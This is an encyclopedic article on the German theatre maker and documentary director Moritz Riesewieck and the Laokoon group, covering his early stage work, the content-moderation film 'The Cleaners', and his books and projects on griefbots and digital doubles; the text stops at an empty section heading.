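# Moritz Riesewieck: theatre, books and documentary films

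## Training, early theatre work and the Laokoon group

Moritz Riesewieck (born 1985 in Herdecke, western Germany) is an author, theatre maker and documentary director. He does most of his work with others, usually Hans Block, a theatre director and musician. Both belong to Laokoon, a group that turns its own research into films, books, stage works and radio plays. Riesewieck's best-known work is about the hidden workers who moderate social media content and the companies that use artificial intelligence to imitate dead people.

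Block and Riesewieck's first film, *The Cleaners* (2018), follows content moderators in Manila. Content moderators are paid to check what users post on a platform and delete what breaks its rules. They often work for a contractor rather than the platform.

A simulation of the dead, also called a griefbot, deadbot or thanobot, is a chatbot, voice or virtual figure that imitates a dead person. Its makers use software to produce new sentences in the person's manner, based on what the person left behind, such as chat messages and voice recordings. "Digital double" is a wider term for any reconstruction of a particular person, living or dead, from their data. The companies that sell simulations of the dead and related services form the digital afterlife industry, the subject of the pair's later film *Eternal You*.

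### Economics, then directing

Riesewieck got his first theatre experience as an assistant director and trainee at three large theatres, the Volksbühne and the Schaubühne in Berlin and the Thalia Theater in Hamburg, according to *Moritz Riesewieck*, a biography on the German film database filmportal. He also studied economics for a year and a half on a scholarship from the Studienstiftung des deutschen Volkes, a national foundation for gifted students. He then switched to directing, which he studied at the Hochschule für Schauspielkunst Ernst Busch, a drama academy in Berlin.

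As a student he showed several projects at festivals, including events at the Maxim Gorki Theater and the HAU in Berlin and the Kaltstart festival in Hamburg. Filmportal also lists a Deutschlandstipendium, a student grant, for him in 2009. Either the year or the name must be inaccurate, because the federal programme of that name paid its first grants in 2011.

### "Woyzeck", "Peer entfällt" and "Voiceck"

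In 2014 the Goethe-Institut, Germany's cultural institute abroad, invited Riesewieck to Mexico City to stage Georg Büchner's *Woyzeck*. Büchner left the play unfinished when he died in 1837. Its hero is a poor soldier who earns extra money by letting a doctor experiment on him, begins to hear voices, and stabs Marie, the mother of his child.

The performance "Peer entfällt" (roughly, "Peer is dropped") dates from the same year. It brought Riesewieck a nomination for the literature prize of the Kulturkreis der deutschen Wirtschaft, an association through which German businesses support the arts.

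"Voiceck" followed in 2015 as his diploma production. Human Rights Watch's film festival describes it in *Moritz Riesewieck* as a Spanish and German production. The title seems to combine the English word "voice" with "Woyzeck", and the piece probably grew out of the work in Mexico, given its languages and date. His biographers list where these three productions went and what they won, but none describes the staging, so it is hard to judge how far the early theatre resembled his later work.

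The Heidelberger Stückemarkt invited "Voiceck" in 2015. This annual festival of new drama, founded in 1984 at the theatre in Heidelberg, brings in premieres from across the German-speaking countries and since 2001 has also featured the theatre of a guest country, according to the event listing *Heidelberger Stückemarkt*. Mexico, one of the past guests, was evidently the guest country in 2015, since the Goethe-Institut's list of visiting productions, *Gastspiele in Deutschland 2015 Englisch*, places "Amarillo" by Gabriel Contreras and "Se rompen las olas" by Mariana Villegas in Heidelberg that year. A bilingual piece by a director who had just worked in Mexico City would have suited such a programme well, which helps to explain the invitation.

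Riesewieck also received the Elsa Neumann scholarship of the state of Berlin, though sources differ on the year and the reason. Filmportal's German text dates the award to 2015 and cites "innovative works", while its English version, also titled *Moritz Riesewieck*, names "Voiceck" as the piece that won it. Human Rights Watch dates it to 2016 and says it was for innovative theatre. *Moritz Riesewieck*, by the Bosnian civic organisation Zašto ne, also gives 2015 but describes a research scholarship for his investigation of hidden digital labour in the Philippines.

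An award made in 2015 and paid out into 2016 would fit both dates. Zašto ne's version of the reason for the award deserves some weight because it is the only one that names a project. It also gives Riesewieck's age as 30, so it dates from 2015 or 2016, close to the award. If it is right, public money for young artists helped pay for the inquiry that led to *The Cleaners*, and the scholarship marks the point at which his career moved away from theatre.

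Riesewieck continued to work in theatre, however. Diaphanes' *Moritz Riesewieck*, a note by the publisher of one of his texts, lists work at Schauspiel Dortmund and at the International Forum of the Berlin Theatertreffen, a leading festival of German-language theatre. By 2016 he was giving a lecture performance, a researched talk that uses theatrical techniques, at the Theatertreffen and at re:publica, a Berlin conference on digital society. Its subject was what he called digital cleansing.

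### Who founded Laokoon, and when

Filmportal has the fullest account of the group's beginnings. It says Riesewieck founded Laokoon in 2012 with Tina Ebert, as an association of artists and natural scientists who would develop ways of telling a story across several media, and that Block joined in 2015. Zašto ne says Riesewieck founded the group in 2014 and mentions no partner. The International Film Festival Rotterdam's *Hans Block* says Block and Riesewieck had worked together under the name Laokoon since 2007.

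The Rotterdam festival's date of 2007 probably confuses the group's founding with the start of Block and Riesewieck's collaboration. According to Filmportal, the two also worked together on and off from 2007, but it treats this as separate from the founding. There is less evidence for choosing between 2012 and 2014. The 2012 date comes with a named co-founder, which counts in its favour, while the 2014 date comes from a biography written only a year or two after the event.

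How the two men met is also a little unclear. According to CERN's speakers' biography, *Hans Block and Moritz Riesewieck*, they met at theatre school in Berlin. But Block studied music first and only began studying directing at the Ernst Busch academy in 2010. If they were already collaborating in 2007, either they met elsewhere or Block was working with theatre students before he enrolled.

Block had a separate career before and during the early years of the group. He trained as a drummer at Berlin's Universität der Künste, and in 2014 he joined the artistic direction of the Box, the studio stage of Schauspiel Frankfurt. Human Rights Watch's *Hans Block* lists Knut Hamsun's *Mysterien* and Dostoevsky's *Aufzeichnungen aus dem Kellerloch* (*Notes from Underground*) among his productions there.

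Laokoon began as an association of artists and scientists, but by about 2018 Diaphanes and Human Rights Watch were describing it as a label for the joint work of Block and Riesewieck. More recent accounts, including CERN's *Block, Hans (Laokoon)*, list Block, Riesewieck and Cosima Terrasse as members, but no longer Ebert. Works credited to Laokoon can therefore be by different people, depending on the date. An early piece such as "The emptiness of the sky", which Zašto ne places at the Berlin theatre Ballhaus Ost, may not have involved Block or Terrasse.

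CERN and the design festival Vienna Design Week, in its *Gruppe Laokoon*, both list radio plays among the group's formats but give no titles. The radio play "Don Don Don Quijote – Attackéee" is Block's own work, not a Laokoon production. The Ernst Busch academy co-produced it, and it won the main prize at the Prix Marulić, an international festival of audio drama, in 2015.

Laokoon is named after the Trojan priest Laocoön, who in Virgil's telling warns his city against the wooden horse left by the Greeks. The Trojans take it in anyway. Filmportal connects the name with the group's interest in "invisible" content, and Human Rights Watch describes the group's aim as revealing "the Trojan horses of our time". According to CERN, the horse in *The Cleaners* is the apparently safe internet that billions of people use every day, which conceals the labour that keeps it safe.

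### From research to the stage

According to CERN, Block and Riesewieck bonded over a wish to do research instead of directing more traditional plays. They start their projects with an investigation and choose the medium later. Maja Lendzian, introducing an issue of the magazine of the German broadcaster WDR, recalled that their work on content moderation began only when the system once failed and they wondered who disposes of the internet's "digital rubbish", and that the search for an answer took them to the Philippines. Riesewieck used the research in a lecture performance and a book of his own before the two men made a film from it.

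Their training in theatre remained useful in work that had little to do with plays. In September 2021 they appeared at PACT Zollverein, a centre for performing arts in Essen, with "bits and pieces", which combined data analysis with the way actors develop a character. PACT Zollverein's *laokoon* (2021) describes the problem as what anyone can conclude about a personality from the behavioural data that Google and Facebook collect, and what such a profile does to a person's sense of being an autonomous individual. An actor preparing a role has only words and actions on paper and has to work out the person behind them. A company that builds a profile makes the same kind of inference from searches and clicks. When an actor works from the data, an audience can watch that inference take place and see how much of it is guesswork.

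Block, Riesewieck and Terrasse applied this way of working to simulations of the dead in *Keine Menschenseele* ("Not a Soul"). They jointly conceived, wrote and staged the play, which opened on 24 May 2022 at the Kasino, a smaller stage of Vienna's Burgtheater. The Vienna literary scholar Kira Kaufmann reviewed it at length in *Die spitzen Speere der Gruppe ‚Laokoon‘* (2022). The title, "the sharp spears of the group Laokoon", refers to the priest's spear.

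The play opens in the dark with scraps of speech. Lights then reveal steel cabins containing four bots in orange, green, pink and blue, with inflated shiny black trousers. The bots are digital doubles of dead people. Actors play them, but they speak with AI-generated voices, which separates voice from body. The group both wrote about speech synthesis and used it to make the play. In the programme booklet, Laokoon described its task as punching holes in the "black boxes" of the digital world and judging nothing before it had got to the bottom of it.

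One of the four, Peter, is a young entrepreneur who prepared the stored data from which the bots speak. His role model is Faber, the nineteenth-century inventor of a talking machine called the Euphonia. The other three are Ella, a former climate activist, an old man named Walter, and Luziwuzi, an eloquent and megalomaniac Habsburg. The bots first have to learn to speak and to name the things around them, and they become fluent only gradually. Much of the comedy comes from their data. Luziwuzi's marriage proposal fails badly because his makers fed him German classical literature to bring him as close as possible to the original.

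Then Ella decides to die. She seems to regret having led fellow activists to their deaths in a hunger strike in which they also refused water. Peter is surprised, and rather pleased, that the program has gone beyond what he put into it. Kaufmann sees a problem with Ella's decision, because a machine does not get tired and cannot die. One can only cut off its power. Kaufmann wonders whether a conscience could arise from a person's chat messages and concludes that it probably could not, though she finds the idea hopeful.

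Here the play goes beyond what research can support. Synthetic voices of the dead already existed in 2022, and the audience had been listening to artificial voices all evening, but the playwrights invented the bot that repents. This makes for good drama, but it also gives the technology an inner life that nothing in the underlying method supports, and it could leave spectators with a higher opinion of such systems than the investigation warranted. Kaufmann found the play most compelling where the bots' language breaks down and their ways of speaking collide, and less so where it evokes a threatening continuity between the living and the dead.

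She was most unsettled by how others might use the words people leave behind. Luziwuzi sends political messages after his death and wants to influence the present. Kaufmann reads him as a warning and compares him to deepfakes, fabricated recordings of people saying things they never said.

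## The hidden work of content moderators: Digitale Drecksarbeit and The Cleaners

Riesewieck and Block trace their work on content moderation to a single video. On 23 March 2013, Facebook users found footage of an older man raping a young girl in their news feeds. Block and Riesewieck write in *The price of a "clean" internet* that users shared it 16,000 times and "liked" it 4,000 times before Facebook removed it. The two men wondered how it had got onto the site and why they so rarely saw anything like it.

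Their search for an answer led them to Sarah T. Roberts, an American information studies scholar who researches paid moderation and later advised them on the film. In a No Film School interview about *The Cleaners* (2018), Block recalled that Roberts pointed them to Manila, where thousands of young people were screening material for eight to ten hours a day.

Finding out which firms employed the moderators was difficult because outsourcing companies gave the job other names and bound their staff to secrecy, even towards their families. Block and Riesewieck (2018) report in *What we don't see* that moderators working for Facebook could refer to it only as the "Honey Badger Project". In an interview with the journalist Tobias Maier, *Viele motivieren sich mit ihrer Religion* ("Many motivate themselves with their religion"; Maier, 2017), Riesewieck said that the call centres used private police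 to watch their staff, and that threats of fines and prison kept people from talking to foreign reporters. When the researchers hired a student to ask around near one call centre, photographs of her soon appeared with a warning not to speak to her.

Accounts differ on how long the research took. Bosse (2019), in *Digitale Drecksarbeit*, credits Riesewieck with more than a year of research in Manila, while the Inquirer's *‘Cyber cleaners’ in PH* (2018) says the German crew spent almost a month in the country. The longer figure probably covers the whole period of travelling back and forth, and the shorter one a single stay. According to the Philippine news site Rappler, the crew spoke to 15 to 20 moderators. These moderators were willing to risk breaking a contract, so their stories are good evidence of what can happen in the job, but much weaker evidence of how often it does.

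### The lectures of 2016

Block and Riesewieck meant to turn the research into a play. Riesewieck first presented it in his 2016 lecture performances at the Theatertreffen and re:publica, where he shared a session with Roberts. The abstract, preserved in TIB's *Commercial content Moderation*, already contains the religious argument of his later book. According to the abstract, God once wanted to sacrifice himself for sinners, and now Filipino moderators do so. It ends with the question of whether this is the Passion story of the internet age.

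re:publica's own report on the session mistakes Roberts for a moderator, but it records what the speakers argued. Roberts said that one large Silicon Valley company had tolerated footage from the war in Syria while deleting videos of violence in Mexico's drug war, which she took as a sign that such decisions serve political agendas. Riesewieck called the moderators a "digital garbage disposal". The newspaper *taz* put it to him that somebody has to filter the rubbish, and he agreed. He had no alternative to offer, only the demand that people who are spared the images should at least look into the reasons for them.

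PBS's *The Cleaners* (2018) dates Riesewieck's work at Theater Dortmund to about the same time but doesn't give its title or subject. That work may have been the play he and Block had planned.

The film came about because of a lecture in Berlin, where Block and Riesewieck presented their first research trip. Block told No Film School that the German media took up the story and film producers telephoned the next day. He did not say which lecture, but re:publica fits best, since he said in January 2018 that they had spent two years on the film. Cabana, in *Film Review*, writes that shooting began in 2015 and was followed by eight months of travel between Berlin and Manila to track down companies and win their employees' trust, though that sounds more like the research than the shoot.

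### From a reported post to a decision

dtv published Riesewieck's book *Digitale Drecksarbeit* ("Digital Dirty Work") in September 2017. Its subtitle, *Wie uns Facebook & Co. von dem Bösen erlösen* ("How Facebook and Co. Deliver Us from Evil"), borrows from the Lord's Prayer. Riesewieck describes Facebook as a "walled garden", a business term for a service that offers so much that customers have no reason to leave. He argues that the owner of such a garden wants it to look natural and so has to hide the gardeners, who in Facebook's case are the content moderators.

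According to Block and Riesewieck, a moderator sees a post only after software flags a suspicious image or text during upload, or a user reports it. In *Meet the people who scar themselves to clean up our social media*, Roberts describes how the platform collects the flagged posts and streams them to workers at an outside call centre, who cannot know what will come up next. The moderator looks at each post and clicks "ignore" to leave it online or "delete" to remove it.

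Riesewieck told Maier that moderators have three to five seconds for each decision. When one of them worked on his laptop in front of the directors, Block saw him decide within two. No Film School gives a workload of 25,000 posts a day, a figure that many reports on the film repeat, but it is hard to reconcile with these times. An eight-hour shift has 28,800 seconds, which would leave little more than one second per post. At three to five seconds each, a moderator would get through roughly 6,000 to 10,000 posts. The Inquirer gives 25,000 as the number of items that all Filipino moderators together erase in a day, which would come to only a few for each of the thousands of people involved. A safer figure is thousands a day for each moderator. Block and Riesewieck speak in their talk of thousands of images in one shift, and Roberts also writes of "perhaps thousands" of decisions a day.

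Videos take longer, and moderators may not skip through them. According to Bosse, the system alerts a supervisor whenever a moderator stops a video before the end. Moderators who stop videos early more than three times in a month, or who miss the minimum number of images, lose their jobs. The Los Angeles Times' *Chilling documentary ‘The Cleaners’ explores the costs of a corporately sanitized Internet* (2018) notes that supervisors check only a small share of moderators' decisions. The incentives therefore favour speed over accuracy.

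Moderators are trained for three to five days, Block said in the talk. The film shows one consequence when a moderator explains a notorious photograph from Abu Ghraib prison, of an American soldier terrorising a prisoner with a dog. He mistakes the soldier for an Islamic State fighter and concludes that the picture must be deleted. Another moderator, who specialises in pornography, knew nothing about it when she started. TechYes' *The Cleaners is a riveting documentary* (2018) highlights both scenes.

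Riesewieck gives the example of the photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam, which moderators took for child pornography. He said that they tend to delete too much when in doubt. Some cases would be hard for anyone to judge, however much time they had. For example, Facebook removed a painting of a naked Donald Trump by the American artist Illma Gore. One moderator in the film considers the painting bullying, while other people would call it political speech.

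### Pay and psychological harm

In 2017 Riesewieck said that many moderators earned the equivalent of one dollar an hour, often while supporting a large family. Bosse points out that hiring through subcontractors shields the platforms from criticism of such conditions.

Riesewieck met a moderator in Manila whom Bosse calls "Maggy". She is proud of how fast she works, but she washes compulsively, as though the material on her screen made her dirty. Riesewieck liked to say in his lectures that this rubbish leaves its mark, even if it does not make anyone visibly dirty. Maggy's case also shows that a moderator's pride in the work is poor evidence that it does no harm.

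Riesewieck compares the damage to moderators with what soldiers suffer after war, listing flashbacks, eating disorders, loss of libido and depression. The film describes one man who had to watch live broadcasts of people harming themselves. His employer refused him a transfer, the Inquirer reports, and he later took his own life at work. Riesewieck told the TED audience that this was not an isolated case, "as we've been told". His claim rests on hearsay from inside a secretive industry, and he gave no number.

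In *What we don't see*, Riesewieck and Block argue that trauma arises when people cannot process what they have seen, and that being able to talk about it matters most. Secrecy agreements prevent moderators from doing so. Some firms hire therapists for group sessions, but Riesewieck said that these people were not trained psychotherapists and that moderators often did not dare to speak openly to someone on the company's payroll. Families were little help either, because many Filipinos regard psychological problems as laughable compared with hunger and poverty. The essay cites no study of moderators to support its explanation of trauma, but letting workers talk would be a simple remedy for companies to adopt.

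### Why the Philippines?

Riesewieck's most distinctive claim, which he made at re:publica, is that companies sent the work to the Philippines because 95 per cent of the population was Catholic. This number is too high. The 2015 Philippine census counted about 80 per cent as Roman Catholic. He later told No Film School that 90 per cent were Christian, counting all churches, which is more accurate.

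Riesewieck told Maier that outsourcing firms advertise the Philippines' colonial conversion to Christianity with the promise that its people "share our values". He thought this presumptuous because, in his account, Filipino moderators are far stricter believers than most Americans, obedient to authority and inclined to see the devil at work in sex and rebellion, and they judge posts accordingly. He also said that many moderators are motivated by faith and sacrifice themselves for the sins of others as Jesus did on the cross, though they give up their mental health rather than their bodies. Block said that this had surprised them, and that for most of the people they met the job was "like a religious mission".

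Roberts has studied the same industry for longer and does not use religion to explain where the work is done. She writes that it moves to economies where labour is cheap and young people are eager for jobs. In Manila it goes to the same kind of firms that answer customer calls and process personnel claims for foreign companies. *Commercial Content Moderation*, a topic page of the German news site netzpolitik.org, likewise treats it as one branch of a large outsourcing trade. That trade depends on English, an official language of the Philippines since American rule. According to Jacobin's *The Internet’s Invisible Cleanup Crew*, a review of Roberts's book *Behind the Screen*, Filipinos take moderation jobs when they cannot get better ones in call centres, which suggests that they do not see the work as a calling.

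Moderators also work in San Francisco, Dublin and Berlin, so companies evidently do not need a Catholic workforce. Block himself told the TED audience that the platforms use outsourcing firms "in order to keep the wages low". The work had already moved to Manila because of cost and language, and religion probably helped Philippine firms to sell the service.

The second part of the argument is better supported because it rests on what moderators said about themselves, though it does not fit all of them. One man in the film supports Rodrigo Duterte, who was elected president in 2016 on a promise to clean up the country, and whose campaign against alleged criminals had, by Block's figure, killed about 20,000 people. The moderator says he does for the internet what Duterte does for the Philippines, and compares himself to a sniper. A woman in the film says her parents told her to study so that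 she would not end up cleaning other people's garbage. She became a moderator, and calls it a difficult, dirty job that people do to survive in a poor country.

### From hidden labour to censorship and war

*The Cleaners* premiered at the Sundance festival in January 2018 and reached German cinemas that May. It runs for 88 minutes and follows five moderators. The festival's programme text, reprinted in What Not to Doc's *2018 Sundance Docs in Focus* (2018), calls them "digital scavengers". The directors had no access to a working office and could not show some of their subjects' faces. Riesewieck rejected hidden cameras, and they instead staged the work at night in an office that had already closed, high above the city. He was interested in the situation of a person who sits in a cubicle, feels powerful, and can silence a group on the other side of the world.

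The film then turns to the people these decisions affect. Airwars, a London organisation, collects videos that witnesses post of air strikes in Syria and Iraq, and uses them to document civilian deaths. To a moderator with a few seconds to decide, such footage often looks like terrorist propaganda, and the platforms have promised their advertisers a pleasant environment. So the platforms remove the videos, sometimes before anyone has analysed them, and Airwars tries to copy them first. The people who film the strikes have hardly any other way to reach a large public quickly.

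In Myanmar, the harm came from posts that stayed online. Facebook was a main source of news there, and hate groups used it against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. In the film, Rohingya activist Nay San Lwin accuses Facebook of inflaming the hatred behind the genocide of his people. Deleting more posts would have helped in Myanmar but done damage in Syria. No general rule to delete more or less can solve both problems, so someone has to understand each conflict to decide what to delete.

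Riesewieck and Block see a deeper cause in how platforms make money. They rely mainly on Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, who argues that platforms built to capture attention will favour outrage because outrage captures it. If he is right, moderators are removing material that the platform's design keeps attracting. Using mostly interviews, the film makes a plausible case that the business model rewards extreme posts, but it cannot show how much of the violence in Myanmar would have happened without Facebook.

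Governments also influence what platforms delete. Duke Chronicle's *'The Cleaners' looks at the dark corners of social media* (2018) describes how YouTube and Twitter hide content from users in Turkey when the government there objects, to avoid a ban on the whole site. Riesewieck was nearly as worried about democratic governments. Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017 required large platforms to remove obviously illegal posts within 24 hours. He expected the threat of penalties to make Facebook delete too much. He also expected rulers such as Turkey's president Erdoğan to ask why they should not make the same demands.

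### How critics and companies responded

The Los Angeles Times called the film "chilling" and compared its mood to the paranoid thrillers of the 1970s. TechYes also recommended it, but found it rambling and thought the moderators' personal stories never unify it. The film's wider scope leaves less time for the five moderators in Manila, because much of it is spent on former technology executives and footage of Senate hearings.

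Cabana's objections, in the Toronto newspaper *The Philippine Reporter*, go further. He sees a "weird blind spot" about Philippine religious culture, because a moderator describes her task as hunting for sin and the film does not explain the remark. He also finds that the film shows what moderators do without explaining the social toll, and that it never tells viewers the office is not their real workplace. The objection about religion is significant because Riesewieck had been explaining the matter in lectures and interviews for two years. Without that explanation, a foreign audience may just find the woman odd. The directors spoke openly about the office to No Film School, but cinema audiences would not know this.

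The companies refused to take part, although Riesewieck said that he and Block contacted Facebook repeatedly and tried the other platforms too. In the film the companies appear mainly through the lawyers they sent to the US Senate, where Facebook's Colin Stretch said that about 10,000 people worked on content moderation and security. On 24 April 2018, three months after the premiere, Facebook published its detailed moderation guidelines for the first time and announced a right of appeal. Roberts attributes these changes to pressure from journalists, activists, regulators and researchers in general. Facebook was also facing the Cambridge Analytica scandal that spring, over the misuse of its users' data, so the film was at most a minor cause.

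PBS broadcast the film in the United States on 12 November 2018, and that month the directors showed it to students, journalists and internet experts at the University of the Philippines. PBS lists a nomination for the Grand Jury Prize at Sundance, the German directors' award Metropolis for best documentary direction, and the Prix Europa for best European television documentary. ITVS's *The Cleaners* (2018) also lists an Emmy nomination for outstanding science and technology documentary. The speakers' notes to the TED talk include the 2019 Grimme Audience Award, a nomination for the German Television Award, and screenings at more than 70 festivals.

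### The TED talk and the demand for new institutions

Block and Riesewieck gave their talk at TEDxCERN, an event at the physics laboratory near Geneva, in November 2018. TED published it as *The price of a "clean" internet*. Riesewieck plays a blurred video of an air strike and asks the audience whether they would delete it. He says a child could come across it, then asks what they would do if the video could help to investigate a war crime.

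Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, had suggested letting users set personal filters to choose what they see. Riesewieck and Block act this out on stage. Riesewieck does not mind breasts and cares about global warming but would prefer not to see war, while Block wants no nudity and likes guns. They object that people who never see the same problems cannot discuss them or act on them together.

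They want the public to decide on the rules instead. Block calls for "new, cosmopolitan parliaments" where people would publicly debate what Facebook, Twitter and Google now settle in private. Riesewieck had told Maier a year earlier that the world needed a kind of grassroots United Nations for Facebook, and that the aim should be to take the network over. Neither says who would elect such a body or how it would enforce its decisions. Riesewieck also thought it impossible, under present conditions, to write guidelines that hold worldwide, and a parliament would face the same difficulty. He answers that the utopia lies in the democratic process itself. A parliament would make the rules more legitimate, but people would still have to look at the pictures to apply them.

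Riesewieck's proposals for the moderators themselves were more practical. He backed the demand of BIEN, a small Philippine union still being built up, for a reasonable wage, and also called for individual psychological care, more breaks and more days off. He regarded these measures as short-term relief.

### Automation since the film

Riesewieck told Maier in 2017 that all serious scientists ruled out replacing human moderators with software, because machines could not recognise irony or understand cultural context. YouTube had tried automated moderation that August, and according to Block and Riesewieck its algorithms deleted thousands of videos that activists needed as evidence of war crimes. The technical part of his argument no longer holds up well, since current AI models can often explain a joke or place a photograph in its context. Yet the human work had not disappeared by early 2024,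 when Kloiber (2024), in *Putzkräfte der digitalen Plattformen*, still counted moderators in the thousands worldwide, most of them employed by subcontractors, badly paid and under great time pressure. She writes that they have been organising to defend their rights since the beginning of 2023. Better software also does not resolve an objection Block and Riesewieck raised in 2018, that it is unclear who has to answer for it when a neural network deletes the wrong video and nobody can reconstruct why.

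## Digital doubles: the book on immortality and Made to Measure

After *The Cleaners*, which dealt with the posts that platforms delete, Riesewieck and Block turned to the data that platforms keep. Block says their starting point was a 2015 study in which University of Cambridge researchers reported that a computer needed only 300 Facebook "likes" to judge someone's personality better than the person's partner could. Riesewieck and Block then wrote a book about companies that want to turn such data into a copy of a dead person, and with Terrasse they made *Made to Measure*, an attempt to recreate a living woman from her Google history.

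The Cambridge result concerns five broad traits, such as extraversion. The researchers compared the computer's predictions with people's own answers to a questionnaire that measures those traits. A program can predict the scores well and still be unable to predict what a person would say in everyday conversation.

### One book in two editions

Goldmann published *Die digitale Seele* ("The Digital Soul"), a 592-page hardcover, in September 2020. On 26 April 2022 it published *Vom Ende der Endlichkeit*, a 400-page paperback that it describes as a shortened re-issue of the hardcover. Both editions came out before ChatGPT, when few readers had held a long conversation with a machine.

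In the first part, "Encounters", the authors describe their visits to people who build digital doubles or hope to become one. In the second, "Observations", they discuss how machines learn to talk, whether a laboratory could produce consciousness, how virtual Holocaust survivors affect collective memory, and who owns the data of the dead.

### Religion, mourning and the soul

The argument begins with the pandemic, when hospital rules kept many people from saying goodbye to the dying. *The End of Mortality* (2022), an English extract by Riesewieck and Block, says that many people realized only then how poorly prepared they were for such a loss. For centuries religion had given them a story about what comes after death and rituals for mourning together. Fewer western Europeans now believe that story, and no secular one has replaced it. Start-ups offer digital immortality to fill this gap, and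 see billions of potential customers for it.

Riesewieck and Block say they have no religious leanings, but they defend the word "soul" because people cannot do without it in everyday speech. Neuroscientists prefer to talk about consciousness, which they can measure. Yet hardly anyone thinks that a patient under general anaesthetic has lost her soul, and nobody tells a lover "You make my dopamine levels rise", even if it is true. They conclude that people feel they are more than the sum of their parts, whether or not they believe in God, and that "soul" is the established name for this "more".

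This explains well why the products appeal to people. A widow who already has her husband's messages still misses him, and a company that promises his essence is offering what the archive lacks. The argument is weaker as a guide to the technology. If the soul is what lies behind a person's behaviour, a system trained on records of behaviour is an odd place to look for it. The authors nevertheless call what data analysis reveals the "digital soul", and so concede part of the sales pitch they set out to examine.

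The premise about religion is also doubtful, partly because of evidence in the book's own footnotes. They cite a Pew Research Center survey in which only three western European countries, Belgium, Denmark and Sweden, had a majority who agreed that there is no life after death. In Britain 36 per cent agreed. Riesewieck and Block take this as a sign that people cannot bear the thought of an end. It could equally mean that many people who left the church still take comfort in the idea of an afterlife, in which case the gap in the market is smaller than the book suggests. To support their claim that death is an "unbearable tragedy" for unbelievers, Riesewieck and Block would need to compare how unbelievers and believers grieve, which they do not do where they make the claim.

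The review of *The Digital Soul* in New Books in German is favourable. The reviewer likes the book's approach to AI through popular culture and the humanities, and thinks this sets it apart from others in the field. The reviewer repeats, without questioning it, the idea that society has largely done away with rituals of grief. New Books in German recommends titles to foreign publishers, so its reviews are unlikely to be very critical. The reviewer also mistakes the dead Korean girl Nayeon for her mother.

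### Eternime's waiting list

Eternime, the first company in the book, had a plain green website with the question "Who wants to live forever?" and a button to sign up. Riesewieck and Block registered and learned they were on a waiting list. Nobody answered their email, which did not surprise them after their experience with moderation firms. A former Eternime programmer eventually put them in touch with the company's founder, Marius Ursache, and they visited him in Iași in northern Romania.

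Ursache had studied medicine and theatre before he joined an entrepreneurship programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. His idea there was to let people "Skype with the dead". He wanted to build the avatars by training artificial neural networks on a very large amount of personal data. By his account, 40,000 people registered in the first days. Some had only weeks to live and wanted to preserve memories for their families. He had nothing to give them and could not bring himself to reply. "What could I have said?" he asked the authors. "That it was all just a crazy MIT experiment?"

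The money ran out, his colleagues left one by one, and Ursache moved back in with his parents. He kept the website online because he still hoped the idea would work. Then his best friend, Roca, died in a car accident, and Ursache came to see the project as his life's mission. When the authors met him, he had an app, open to a small group of testers, that collected Facebook posts, calendar entries, movements, fitness data, photos and videos. He still had no avatar that could speak for the dead.

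Riesewieck and Block are gentle with him. They were impressed that he had drawn strength from his grief and thought it too early to say whether his technology would do good or harm. But their own reporting supports a harsher verdict. They write that he had robbed terminally ill people of the chance to find closure, and his sincerity did not bring the product any nearer. The chapter also contains a good counterexample to their thesis about lost rituals. Roca's friends meet once a year, without needing a church or an app, to tell stories about him and sing his favourite songs.

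James Vlahos, a Californian journalist, achieved more with fewer resources. When his father fell ill with cancer, Vlahos recorded long conversations with him about his life and used them to build a chatbot, the "Dadbot". In an interview for *Körper* (2021), a magazine of the theatre Schauspiel Köln, Riesewieck described how the dying father sat in a corner of the living room and watched his wife joke with the prototype. Riesewieck thought the father was losing authority over his own life story. The bot gave the family much comfort after his death. The authors visited later and heard the widow ask it whether it still loved her. She burst into tears when it answered yes. Both reactions seem believable, and the father had at least agreed to take part, whereas Nayeon could not.

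### Jang Ji-sung and Nayeon

In February 2020 the South Korean broadcaster MBC put nine minutes of a documentary on YouTube. More than 18 million people watched Jang Ji-sung meet a virtual version of her daughter Nayeon, who had died of a genetic illness more than three years earlier, at the age of seven. Jang stood in a green-screen studio, wearing a virtual-reality headset and gloves that transmitted her movements. She saw a park where she had often walked with the girl. Nayeon ran towards her from behind a stack of logs and asked, "Mum, where have you been?" Jang repeatedly tried to touch her but reached into empty air, while her husband and their other children watched from a few yards away. At the end the girl lay down to sleep, and a white butterfly settled on her.

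Vive Studios in Seoul spent eight months on the figure. The company extracted Nayeon's voice from home videos and audio recordings, reconstructed her face and body, and combined them with the recorded movements of a living child. Other children spoke her lines, and the technicians mixed their voices with hers. The director worked through terabytes of smartphone videos and photos to capture her personality.

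Riesewieck and Block overstate the case when they call this the first uncanny proof of what such a wealth of data makes possible. The family's recordings supplied Nayeon's face and the sound of her voice, but the production team presumably wrote her words, and no system had worked out from the data what she would say. Riesewieck and Block obscure this difference when they write that Nayeon does not seem to know what will happen after the meeting. Her lines about the future don't quite fit together, but a scripted figure can't know anything. The play *Keine Menschenseele* has the same weakness.

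Riesewieck was more guarded in the *Körper* interview. He said that the experiment had been strongly criticised, that nobody knew its long-term effect on the mind, and that Nayeon's young siblings in particular might confuse the figure with their sister. He also complained that warnings about killer AI and lost jobs focused on the wrong problem. He worried more that people were letting software remember for them, as when the iPhone's photo gallery or Facebook's review of the year selects what was important. People do rely on software in this way, but that is no reason to dismiss the other two worries.

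In one of the book's thought experiments, someone in the early stages of dementia trains a bot with their memories and consults it once those memories have faded. Riesewieck asked whether the personality would then be in the body or in the bot, but left the question open.

### Against the myth of prediction

While the book was still new, Laokoon was already working on a website about living people whose data is analysed by companies. The group explained why in an essay from the pandemic, Kulturstiftung des Bundes' *resist the clairevoyant age*. The essay opens with BlueDot, a Canadian company whose software flagged unusual pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 30 December 2019, ten days before the World Health Organization confirmed the outbreak.

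Laokoon does not dispute that success. The group objects that the future does not simply extend past patterns, and that foresight alone changes little, as the response to climate change shows. It also argues that a prediction can make itself come true. Someone who follows a recommendation because it supposedly suits her produces the data that confirm it. The companies may only need people to believe in prediction.

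The group took much of this from the sociologist Elena Esposito, who compares algorithmic forecasts with ancient oracles. In Esposito and Laokoon's *The Google Instinct*, a conversation with Terrasse, she gives the example of a company that wants to know who will buy a red dress in Berlin on 2 August. If the software picks out one woman and the internet then shows her red dresses for weeks, she becomes more likely to buy one.

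### One woman's Google data

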